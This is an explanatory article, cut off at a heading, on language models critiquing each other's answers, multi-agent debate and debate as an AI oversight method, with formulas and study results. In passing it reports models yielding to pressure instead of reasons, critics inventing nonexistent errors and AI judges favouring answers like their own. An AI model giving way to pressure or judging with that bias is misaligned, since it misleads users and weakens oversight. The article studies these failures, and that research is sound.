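# Cross-model critique and debate between language models: when a second model improves an answer, and how the exchange fails

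## How one model reviews another's answer

People use large language models to answer questions in mathematics, medicine, law and programming, and some of the wrong answers read just like right ones. A common remedy is to have a second model read the first model's answer and write down any errors it finds. The two may then trade a few replies before the exchange ends in a final answer. Researchers have studied this under names like debate, cross-model review and multi-agent debate, mostly hoping that two models will get more questions right than one.

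The *answerer* is the model whose answer is under review. The *critic* reads that answer and either objects to it or accepts it. The *decider* determines the final answer, and may be the answerer, a separate judge model, a vote or a person. A *round* is one pass in which each participant reads the latest messages and replies once. *Cross-model critique* is the procedure in which the answerer and critic are different models, usually from different developers.

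### One exchange, step by step

A grade-school problem can illustrate the parts of a review. Carla is downloading a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a minute. At 40 percent, her computer restarts to install updates, which takes 20 minutes, and she then has to start the download over. How long does it take to download the file? She spends 40 minutes on the lost 80 gigabytes, 20 on the restart and 100 on the full file, for a total of 160 minutes.

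*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes an exchange in which ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answered 120. ChatGPT correctly wrote that Carla has to download all 200 gigabytes again, but in the next line it counted only the "remaining" 120 gigabytes.

Now suppose that a critic reads the question and the working. Its most useful response is an objection that identifies the error. Here, it could write that the last step counts 120 gigabytes, but the download in the question starts over, so the step should be 200 divided by 2, or 100 minutes. This is *supported disagreement*. Checking it takes one look at the question and one division. That saves almost no work over solving a problem this small afresh, but it saves a lot on a long computer program, where the objection might be a single input that makes the program fail.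 The critic could also write only that 120 is wrong, or that its own answer is 100, but this is *bare disagreement*, which gives the answerer nothing to check.

Some systems try to prevent disagreement without reasons by setting a format for the critique. In *PEAR* (2026), a method for routing critiques among several models, the critic receives the other model's answer, reasoning and stated confidence, and must return a verdict and a justification. The method sets no other format requirements, so it still accepts weak justifications.

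The answerer then revises or defends its answer. Under *PEAR*, it marks each critique as accepted or rejected and restates its answer, changed or unchanged, in the same response. In Carla's case, it should revise. But if its first answer had been 160 and the critic had mistakenly objected that only 120 gigabytes were left to download, it should defend that answer by pointing to the sentence about starting over. An answerer that always concedes does well in the first case and badly in the second, though the transcript may look equally courteous in both.

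How strongly models say they agree is a poor guide to whether they have changed their answers, so the answers themselves have to be tracked. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. The share of replies reporting strong agreement was at least 70.7 percent under friendly instructions and at most 19.3 percent under hostile ones. Yet each model's final choice matched its initial choice in over 90 percent of comparisons. The questions had no correct answer, so these results cannot show whether the models were right to keep their choices.

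A defence can provoke another objection, and the two sides may never agree, so designers limit the number of rounds. *EdgeJury* (2026), a system of small models for settings where delay matters, allows one round of review, after which a separate step writes the final answer using the critiques. Du and colleagues mostly used two rounds.

If the two models still disagree when the cap is reached, the final answer depends on who decides. Suppose the answerer has held to 120 and the critic to 160. If the answerer decides, the result is 120. A judge that rereads the question will probably choose 160. A vote between the two models ends in a tie.

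### Forms of the exchange

In *self-critique*, the answerer reviews its own answer in the same conversation, so the review relies on the same training, parameters and preceding text that produced any mistake in the answer. In *fresh-session review*, a new session of the same model receives the finished answer, with or without the original request, but none of the other text that led up to it. In cross-model critique, the reviewer also doesn't receive that text, and it is a different model.

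An experiment that compares self-critique with cross-model critique changes both the conversation and the model, so an improvement could come from either. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separates them by running same-session, fresh-session and cross-model review on the same documents and programs. Song notes that even with this design, a different model may help because it is a better reviewer, not because it is different, and that it matters whether the reviewer sees the original request or only the finished work.

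In *multi-agent debate*, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A vote or consensus then determines the result. Every participant is both answerer and critic. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition of the term. They defined it as a discussion in which two or more AI agents work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. Their definition excludes a single model's reflection on its own answer and one-way feedback, such as a critique that the answerer acts on without replying. It includes debate between copies of one model, so a published result on "debate" may not involve a second model.

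In *judged debate*, models argue about an answer before a judge that did not write it, and the judge rules on whether it is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a simple version in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposes a solution, another agrees or disagrees with it, and a less capable model then labels the solution right or wrong. Multi-agent debate succeeds only if the group's final answer is right, but judged debate also succeeds when the judge rejects a wrong solution, even if no model has produced a right one.

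### Origins

Judged debate was the first of these ideas to be applied to AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work is too complicated for people to assess directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

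In their example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement narrows the dispute until it reaches a point that the judge can settle without fully comparing the two places.

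The method depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test in each setting. They supported it partly with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) calculation can, on its own, check answers to the class of problems called NP, whose solutions come with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be far larger. Perfect debaters do not exist, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is an analogy. In their one experiment, which involved no language, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only a few of them. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The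 debate was also meant for training, after which an agent could answer without debating.

In work first circulated in 2023, Du and colleagues moved the exchange to the point when the model answers a question, and removed the judge. Each copy of the model behind ChatGPT solved the problem alone, then received the other copies' solutions and an instruction to update its answer. If the copies still disagreed at the end, the researchers took the majority answer. The main tests used three copies and two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Reflection" means that one copy criticised its own answer, and "majority vote" means that several copies answered without seeing each other's solutions.

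| Task | One copy | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest in every comparison, though the samples were small. On grade-school mathematics, the margins of error were 3.9 points for the vote and 3.5 for debate, about the size of the gap between their scores.

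Du and colleagues also ran one small trial with two different models. On 20 grade-school problems, Google's Bard solved 11, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17. One of the problems was Carla's download. Bard answered 100 minutes and ChatGPT 120, both wrong, but after reading Bard's solution ChatGPT changed its answer to 160, which is correct. The change is hard to interpret because Bard's solution and ChatGPT's own first attempt both included the remark that the download had to start from the beginning. Bard's text may have helped, or ChatGPT may have needed only a second try.

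Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can improve its answers by reviewing them itself, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted a model to answer, then to review its answer and report problems, then to answer again using the review. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9 percent to 75.1 after one pass and 74.7 after two. GPT-4's fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 and then 89.0, on a sample of 200 questions. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 after one pass, apparently because the wrong options all sounded somewhat relevant and the request for a review pushed the model to switch to another option. On the mathematics test, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

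Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced part of the difference to those experiments' use of the known correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. When they did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on the mathematics test. Stopping there prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall. Without the correct answers, the model has to judge which answers to leave alone, and the models of 2023 did this badly.

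The claim in that paper's title no longer holds in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on several kinds of task, and as a group the models gained from self-correction on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent. Self-correction turned right answers wrong on at most 2.1 percent of those puzzles, compared with up to 13.25 percent of the items in a multiple-choice reasoning test.

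Other recent results are less favourable. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models, which write out long working before answering. Over 90 percent of the re-examinations in that working confirmed the answer already reached, and the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first candidates. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction by five models without such extended working improved 233 answers and worsened 342. When a right answer became wrong, the model's critique had identified a nonexistent problem about 70 percent of the time.

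### When review raises accuracy

All of these results can be described by two kinds of change. A *helpful flip* turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a *harmful flip* turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already divided self-correction in the same way, into the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones. It found that prompting a model to do more of one tended to make it do less of the other.

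Let p be the share of answers that are right before review. Let h be the harmful-flip rate, the fraction of those right answers that review turns wrong, and b the helpful-flip rate, the fraction of the wrong answers that review turns right. After review, p(1 − h) of the answers are right because they were right and stayed so, and (1 − p)b are right because review repaired them:

accuracy after review = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)b

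Subtracting p leaves a change of (1 − p)b − ph. Review therefore helps only if (1 − p)b is larger than ph, or

b/h > p/(1 − p)

Take a critic and an answerer for which h is 0.05 and b is 0.25, so that review is five times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Of 1,000 questions the answerer first gets 700 right. Review spoils 35 of those and repairs 75 of the other 300, and accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.74. Now let the answerer start with 900 right. Review spoils 45 and repairs only 25, and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.88. The reviewing is exactly as good as before, but there are more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair. With these rates the turning point lies at five sixths, or about 83 percent. (*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same formula round after round and derives a ceiling that accuracy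 approaches.)

For an answerer that starts at 90 percent, p/(1 − p) is nine. Tang and Lin (2026) point out in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* that such a model loses accuracy even if it revises its wrong answers at twice the rate of its right ones. The table below gives measured rates. The two Llama rows use counts from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, where models revised their own answers unaided. The other two rows come from Tang and Lin, who told each model that an assistant specialised in the field had given the opposite answer, and gave no reason for that answer.

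| Model and questions | p | h | b | b/h | p/(1 − p) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school mathematics | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra, yes/no professional questions | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 points |
| Claude-Opus-4.8, yes/no professional questions | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 points |

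The Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate of the larger, but still gained 25 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. Claude-Opus-4.8 improved by rarely changing its answers. Out of 249, it corrected four and made three wrong, a net gain of one question.

The formula does not predict h and b, which depend on the answerer, the critic, the questions and the wording of the request. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same initial answers to yes/no reading questions. Accuracy fell on average under all five, and the instructions that pressed hardest for a change added more harmful flips than helpful ones. The rates will probably also change as answerers improve, because the errors a strong model still makes are likely to be hard ones, which a critic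 may miss too. The formula also counts both kinds of flip equally, so someone who minds a new error more than an uncorrected old one would need a higher threshold.

Bare disagreement does not help a competent answerer if the critic objects to right and wrong answers equally often and the answerer gives way equally often in both cases. On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so b equals h, and review helps only an answerer that is wrong more than half the time. With more than two options, review does worse, because some wrong answers change into other wrong answers.

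### The argument for a second model

A second model could supply that relation. Because its training was different, it may detect an error that the answerer cannot, and if it explains the error, the answerer or a judge can confirm it and leave right answers alone. That would raise b and keep h low. This argument has five premises. They are not all strictly necessary (a new session of the same model can catch a careless arithmetic slip), but the case for using another model weakens if any of them fails.

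1. The two models make different mistakes. A critic that would have given the same wrong answer has nothing to object to. If both models charge Carla for only 120 gigabytes after the restart, they will agree on 120 minutes, and no number of rounds is likely to help.

2. The critic's objections carry reasons that someone can check, such as a faulty step, a failing input or a source. Otherwise the decider has only the fact of disagreement to go on, and has to guess which model is more reliable.

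3. The decider is able to check those reasons, and does so. Elasky and colleagues state a version of this for judged debate: the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's words as a claim to verify.

4. The answerer changes its answer because of the reasons, and not because another model disagrees, sounds like an expert or keeps repeating itself. Giving way to pressure produces some helpful flips too, which is why a count of corrected errors can make a bad procedure look good.

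5. The gain is worth its cost. In the procedure of Huang and colleagues, one round of review took three model calls where a plain answer took one. The same computation could go to a stronger model, or to self-consistency, which means sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer.

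## Whether a different model makes different mistakes

Two models make mistakes *independently* if knowing that one got a question wrong doesn't help you guess whether the other did. Suppose an answerer and a critic would each get 80 percent of a set of questions right working alone. If their mistakes are independent, the critic will be wrong on 20 percent of the questions the answerer misses, so both will be wrong on 4 percent of the set. In practice, models tend to have *correlated errors*, which means they miss the same questions more often than they would by chance. With a correlation of 0.4, both would be wrong on 10.4 percent of the set, and the critic would be wrong on 52 percent of the questions the answerer misses.

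It also matters whether two models give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the disagreement may prompt someone to check. A critic can sometimes notice a faulty step in the solution to a problem it could not have solved alone, so correlation between two models' answers is only indirect evidence of how well one can review the other.

A different model may catch an error that the answerer missed because it was trained differently, because it starts without the conversation that led to the error, or because it is a more capable reviewer. A fresh session of the answerer would also start without that conversation. If the critic is just more capable, that is still a reason to use it, but the advice should then be to use the best reviewer available, even if that is the model that wrote the answer.

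### An experiment with planted errors

Song gave several reviewers the same flawed work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. The errors included false statements, contradictions and missing functions. Each reviewer returned a list of findings, and a program compared the list with the planted errors.

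Each of the ten conditions had 90 sessions, for a total of 900. Opus reviewed its own work in four conditions. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper and less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it saw the artifact either alone or with the original request. Before the analysis, Song discarded 30 sessions with doubtful records and 14 failed calls.

In the table below, precision is the percentage of a review's findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the percentage of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table omits the tenth condition, a repeat review in the same conversation, which had the lowest F1.

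| Reviewer | Saw the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Opus, fresh session | no | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Opus, same conversation | yes | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
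| Opus, fresh session | yes | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |

GPT-5.4 came first with 32.3, against 28.6 for the better of the two fresh Opus sessions. The difference was not statistically significant. That does not make the two equal, since 30 artifacts may be too few to tell them apart. Nobody did well: even GPT-5.4 missed about three planted errors in five. (The low precision is partly an artefact, because a reviewer that found a real but unplanted defect got a false alarm for it.)

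Flash's findings were the most precise in the experiment, but it made so few correct ones that it scored no higher than Opus rereading its own work in the same conversation. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Flash was 8.3 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and a fresh Opus session. So the choice of reviewer seems to have mattered more than whether the reviewer was a different model, though Song notes that this comparison would not be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

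The better argument for using a second model is that it finds different errors. In the first run, a fresh Opus session found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4, shown only the artifact, found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7 percent), while two fresh Opus sessions found 64 between them (42.7 percent). With the same number of reviews, the mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors (95 percent confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

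But GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus sessions combined, so much of the mixed pair's lead could come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. In a fairer comparison, against two GPT-5.4 reviews, the lead shrank: the mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that was not significant.

### How far the two reviewers were from independent

The same counts can be compared with what independent reviewers would have found. Opus found 37.3 percent of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7 percent. If GPT-5.4 had been just as likely to find an error that Opus caught as one that it missed, their combined coverage would have been

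0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) = 0.641

or about 96 errors. They found 85. They should have had about 24 errors in common, and they had 35.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. All reviewers find glaring errors more easily than subtle ones, so even unrelated reviewers would overlap more than the formula predicts. Opus still overlapped less with GPT-5.4 than with itself. Across all runs, Opus and GPT-5.4 shared 46 percent of their findings on average, compared with 52 percent for two fresh Opus sessions. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third model raised coverage only from 56.7 to 58.0 percent.

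The averages also hide a reversal between code and tutorials. On code, a fresh Opus session had an F1 of 40.7, against 37.2 for GPT-5.4, which found slightly more of the errors (40.0 percent against 36.7) but raised more false alarms. On tutorials, all six cross-model conditions scored between 30.1 and 42.1, while the four in which Opus reviewed itself scored between 17.4 and 24.5. Even Flash beat every form of self-review there, which is the experiment's best evidence that using a different model can itself help. That evidence comes from only ten tutorials with 50 planted errors, and Song did not test it for significance.

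A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 cross-model false alarms to the reviewer's training. In 136 of those, the reviewer had objected that some feature or tool did not exist. These counts are rough because Song did not check the classification by hand. A model can't know about a tool released after its training unless it can look it up, so an older critic is likely to wrongly object when a newer answerer mentions one. If the answerer accepts the objection, it will delete a correct statement.

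Generalising from this study would be risky. One model wrote all the artifacts, all in Korean. Each capability level had only one reviewer, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-5.4 did well because it differs from Opus or because it is good at reviewing. Nobody audited the matching program, which could credit a finding for having the right line number even if it described a different problem. The program also looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted their findings.

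Song also tried the two-review comparison on published results from ReaLMistake, a 2024 test in which models look for errors in other models' responses. Replacing the second self-review with a review by a different model raised the share of errors found by 0.5 percentage points (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). This does not support the main result, but it does little to refute it, because the reviewers were older models and the task was different.

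### Shared wrong answers

Much larger studies have compared the answers that models give on their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the one with 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42 percent of the time, and random choices would have matched 13 percent of the time.

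Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so any two test-takers can be expected to pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. The worry for someone choosing a critic is that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers. On the smaller leaderboard, this agreement rose by 2.2 points when two models came from the same company, and by 5.5 points with a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy, whichever companies had made them. A stronger critic makes fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them will be mistakes the answerer also makes.

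Different companies may offer the same model under different brand names. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions just by both being right. Their measure is

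similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with those accuracies would show. A value of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. The measure uses the probability that a model gives to each option, so two models that lean only slightly towards the same answer count as less alike than two that are sure of it. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

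Nine models also judged other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right, and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. A critic with the same bias will approve answers it should have questioned.

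Faulty answer keys are one reason to doubt that strong models are converging as fast as these two studies suggest. Both studies used questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, or a harder version of it, and human annotators have since corrected part of the original. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. As models make fewer real errors, these questions make up a larger share of the recorded errors.

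Another explanation for shared mistakes is that some questions are hard for every model. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, applied the measure of Goel and colleagues to 27,842 questions and found a median similarity of 0.498. Adjusting for the difficulty of each question left a median correlation of −0.018. In a separate panel of ten models, a small positive dependence between families remained after the adjustment. However, these adjustments estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so they can't distinguish a blind spot that all the models share from a hard question.

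Why a critic missed an error affects what to try next. If it missed the error mostly because the problem is hard, switching to another developer's model of the same strength will not help much, but a stronger model or an outside check, such as running the code, might.

### What a panel of reviewers is worth

Correlation also limits how much can be gained by adding more reviewers. Suppose that n reviewers each score an answer, that each score has error variance σ², and that the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The average of the n scores then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent reviewers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of reviewers:

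m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, eight reviewers have an effective number of 8/3.1, or about 2.6. Two reviewers have an effective number of about 1.5, and adding more reviewers can never raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for a real panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors, r, was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair. Keeping only the best model from each developer left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. The two models with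 the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a pair, and it explained only 6.8 percent of the panel's shortfall from the score independent judges would have achieved. This is hard to reconcile with Zinner's result unless many of the questions that are hard for models are not hard for people. "Wrong" is an imprecise label here, though, because it means disagreeing with the majority of people, and that majority reached 80 percent on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs.

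Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels on something much closer to everyday review. Up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers that researchers had submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans did. But the eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. (The 2.6 worked out above falls in this range by coincidence. Mueller's unit is a human reviewer, and human reviewers' errors are correlated too.)

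Averaging reviews can hide a problem that only one reviewer noticed. Critique can avoid this, because one good objection is enough if someone acts on it. But when Mueller pooled everything the eight models had raised, the list still lacked 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had pointed out. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that this measure leaves out any real problems the models may have found and the humans missed. The human judgments used as the standard could also be wrong.

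Mueller tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, prompts about the weaknesses the models had missed, and instructions not to conform. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. The shared errors also carried over to the final decision. According to Newsroom America, when nine AI systems had to accept or reject each paper after reading AI reviews, all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers, compared with 5.8 percent after reading human reviews.

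In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The study lists the same redundancy as a weakness of AI reviewers. Three AI reviewers of one paper tended to make much the same criticisms, so the second and third often added little.

Models that share blind spots can still reach very different verdicts. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Anthropic's Haiku rated 7 percent of them a weak accept or better, Sonnet 17 percent, and the other four between 80 and 99 percent. Their rankings of the papers also matched poorly, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.66. A strict critic paired with a lenient answerer will raise many objections, but its strictness is not evidence that it has found anything the answerer missed.

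### Better or different

A critic might be worth having for its skill alone. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared single AI reviews of 124 draft papers with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, from a service at Harvard that the papers' authors rated highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft, and GPT-5.5 judged which review was better. The AI reviews won on every criterion, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. Former journal editors, who compared a sample without knowing who wrote them, also preferred the AI reviews.

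Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that an AI judge may prefer AI reviews because the two models reason in similar ways, and that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to assess scientific depth. The bias that Goel and colleagues found gives the first objection some support, because that bias remains when the judge comes from another company. King and Worthington anticipated the problem. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the preference, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. They did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

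Their result does not conflict with Mueller's, because one AI reviewer may well be better than one human even if seven more add little. Both studies used research that people had submitted, so neither tested how well a model reviews another model's work, which matters most for cross-model critique. A model that is very good at finding human mistakes may still overlook the mistakes of a model much like itself.

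When you have to choose between more skilled models and more varied ones, skill may matter more. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, studied a method in which several models answer a question and another model combines their answers into one. With six different models supplying the answers, it had a win rate of 59.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. When all six answers came from the best of those models instead, the win rate was 65.7 percent.

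That test mixed the best model with five much weaker ones, though. The best model had a win rate of 53.1 percent on its own, and the others had between 25.4 and 43.9, so mixing meant replacing good answers with worse ones. In a second test, with three specialised models, Li and colleagues compared 13 mixtures with repeated answers from whichever model was best at the task. Repetition won every time, but on general exam questions, where the three models were closest in ability, it won by only 69.0 percent to 68.9. On a combined task in which each model was best at one part, two of the mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

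The result applies only loosely to review, because the combining model receives six complete answers and no criticism of them. However, Song's overall scores for Flash also suggest that being a different model does not make up for a critic's weakness.

Other experiments favour mixing. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a team of different models beat a team built from the best single model on formal logic whenever each team had four or more agents, by as much as 14 points with eight. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the conflicting results. Picking the highest-scoring models often produces a redundant team. When the selection also accounted for how much the models' errors overlapped, accuracy rose with all four methods of combining their answers.

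A critic could be picked the same way, by running the candidates on a sample of the real task with known answers and seeing which of them get right what the answerer gets wrong. This takes more work than choosing a model from another company, but the company is a poor guide to which mistakes a model makes. When Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed together, the groups had almost nothing to do with who had developed them.

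## Disagreement with and without reasons

A critic that makes different mistakes from the answerer is useful only if it can pass on what it has noticed. Suppose a user asks for a short program that returns the largest number in a list. The answerer's program starts with a "best so far" of 0 and replaces it with each larger number it reaches. One critic writes, "This program is wrong." Another writes that the program returns 0 for the list −3, −8, although 0 is not in the list.

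Both critics are right, but the first offered bare disagreement and the second supported disagreement. Anyone can run the program on −3, −8 and see that it gives 0. The failing input also suggests the fix, which is to start from the first number in the list instead of from 0. "This program is wrong" could be said of any program, even a correct one, so the answerer has to look for a fault without knowing whether there is one.

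Giving a reason matters just as much when the critic is mistaken, because the answerer can't distinguish a mistaken verdict from a correct one if neither comes with a reason. If the program had started from the first number, it would have returned −3 on that list, and the answerer could have dismissed the objection, although that would not have proved that the program works on every list.

Researchers who study feedback make the same distinction. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a method for training models on critiques, an "indicative" critique contains only a verdict on the solution, while a longer kind evaluates the solution step by step before reaching a verdict. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared three messages to models that had got a question wrong: a plain statement that the answer was wrong, an explanation of the error written by the same model, and an explanation written by a more capable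 model. The models writing the explanations could see the correct answer but were told not to reveal it, so that the answerer couldn't simply copy it. Seeing the answer also made their explanations better informed than most critiques, because a critic in ordinary use has no answer key.

### What a bare verdict is worth

A bare verdict is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that 80 percent of the answerer's answers are right, and that the critic objects to 70 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. When the critic objects, the probability that the answer is right is

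P(right | critic objects) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.30 ≈ 0.53

The objection has lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.53, which is a lot for one short sentence. But the answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and if it is wrong, nobody knows what to fix. (An answer that this critic accepts is right with probability 0.64/0.70, or about 0.91.)

Out of 1,000 answers, the critic objects to 160 of the 800 right ones and 140 of the 200 wrong ones. On yes/no questions, an answerer that switches its answer whenever the critic objects ends with 780 right answers, 20 fewer than if it had ignored the critic. Its helpful-flip rate is 3.5 times its harmful-flip rate, but an answerer that starts at 80 percent accuracy needs a ratio above 4 to improve.

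Suppose the answers are programs, and the same critic names a supposedly failing input with every objection. The answerer runs the program on that input before deciding whether to change it. This confirms the 140 objections to wrong programs and rules out the 160 objections to right ones. If the answerer repairs all 140 wrong programs, it ends with 940 right. That is the upper limit, because repairs sometimes fail, a critic may name the wrong input, and someone has to know what the correct output would be. The critic is no better than before at telling right programs from wrong ones, so the answerer gains only because it can now check which objections are correct.

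The value of a bare verdict depends on the two rates, 70 and 20 percent, and neither appears in the message. A critic that objects to 45 percent of all answers, right or wrong, could send the same message, and the probability should stay at 0.80. So the decider needs the critic's track record on similar questions, and a good record on arithmetic is weak evidence of accuracy on law. A repeated objection from the same critic adds little, because whatever made it object the first time will probably make it object again. An objection from a second critic with the same rates would lower the probability to about 0.25 if the two erred independently, but models often miss the same questions.

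### How models react to a bare verdict

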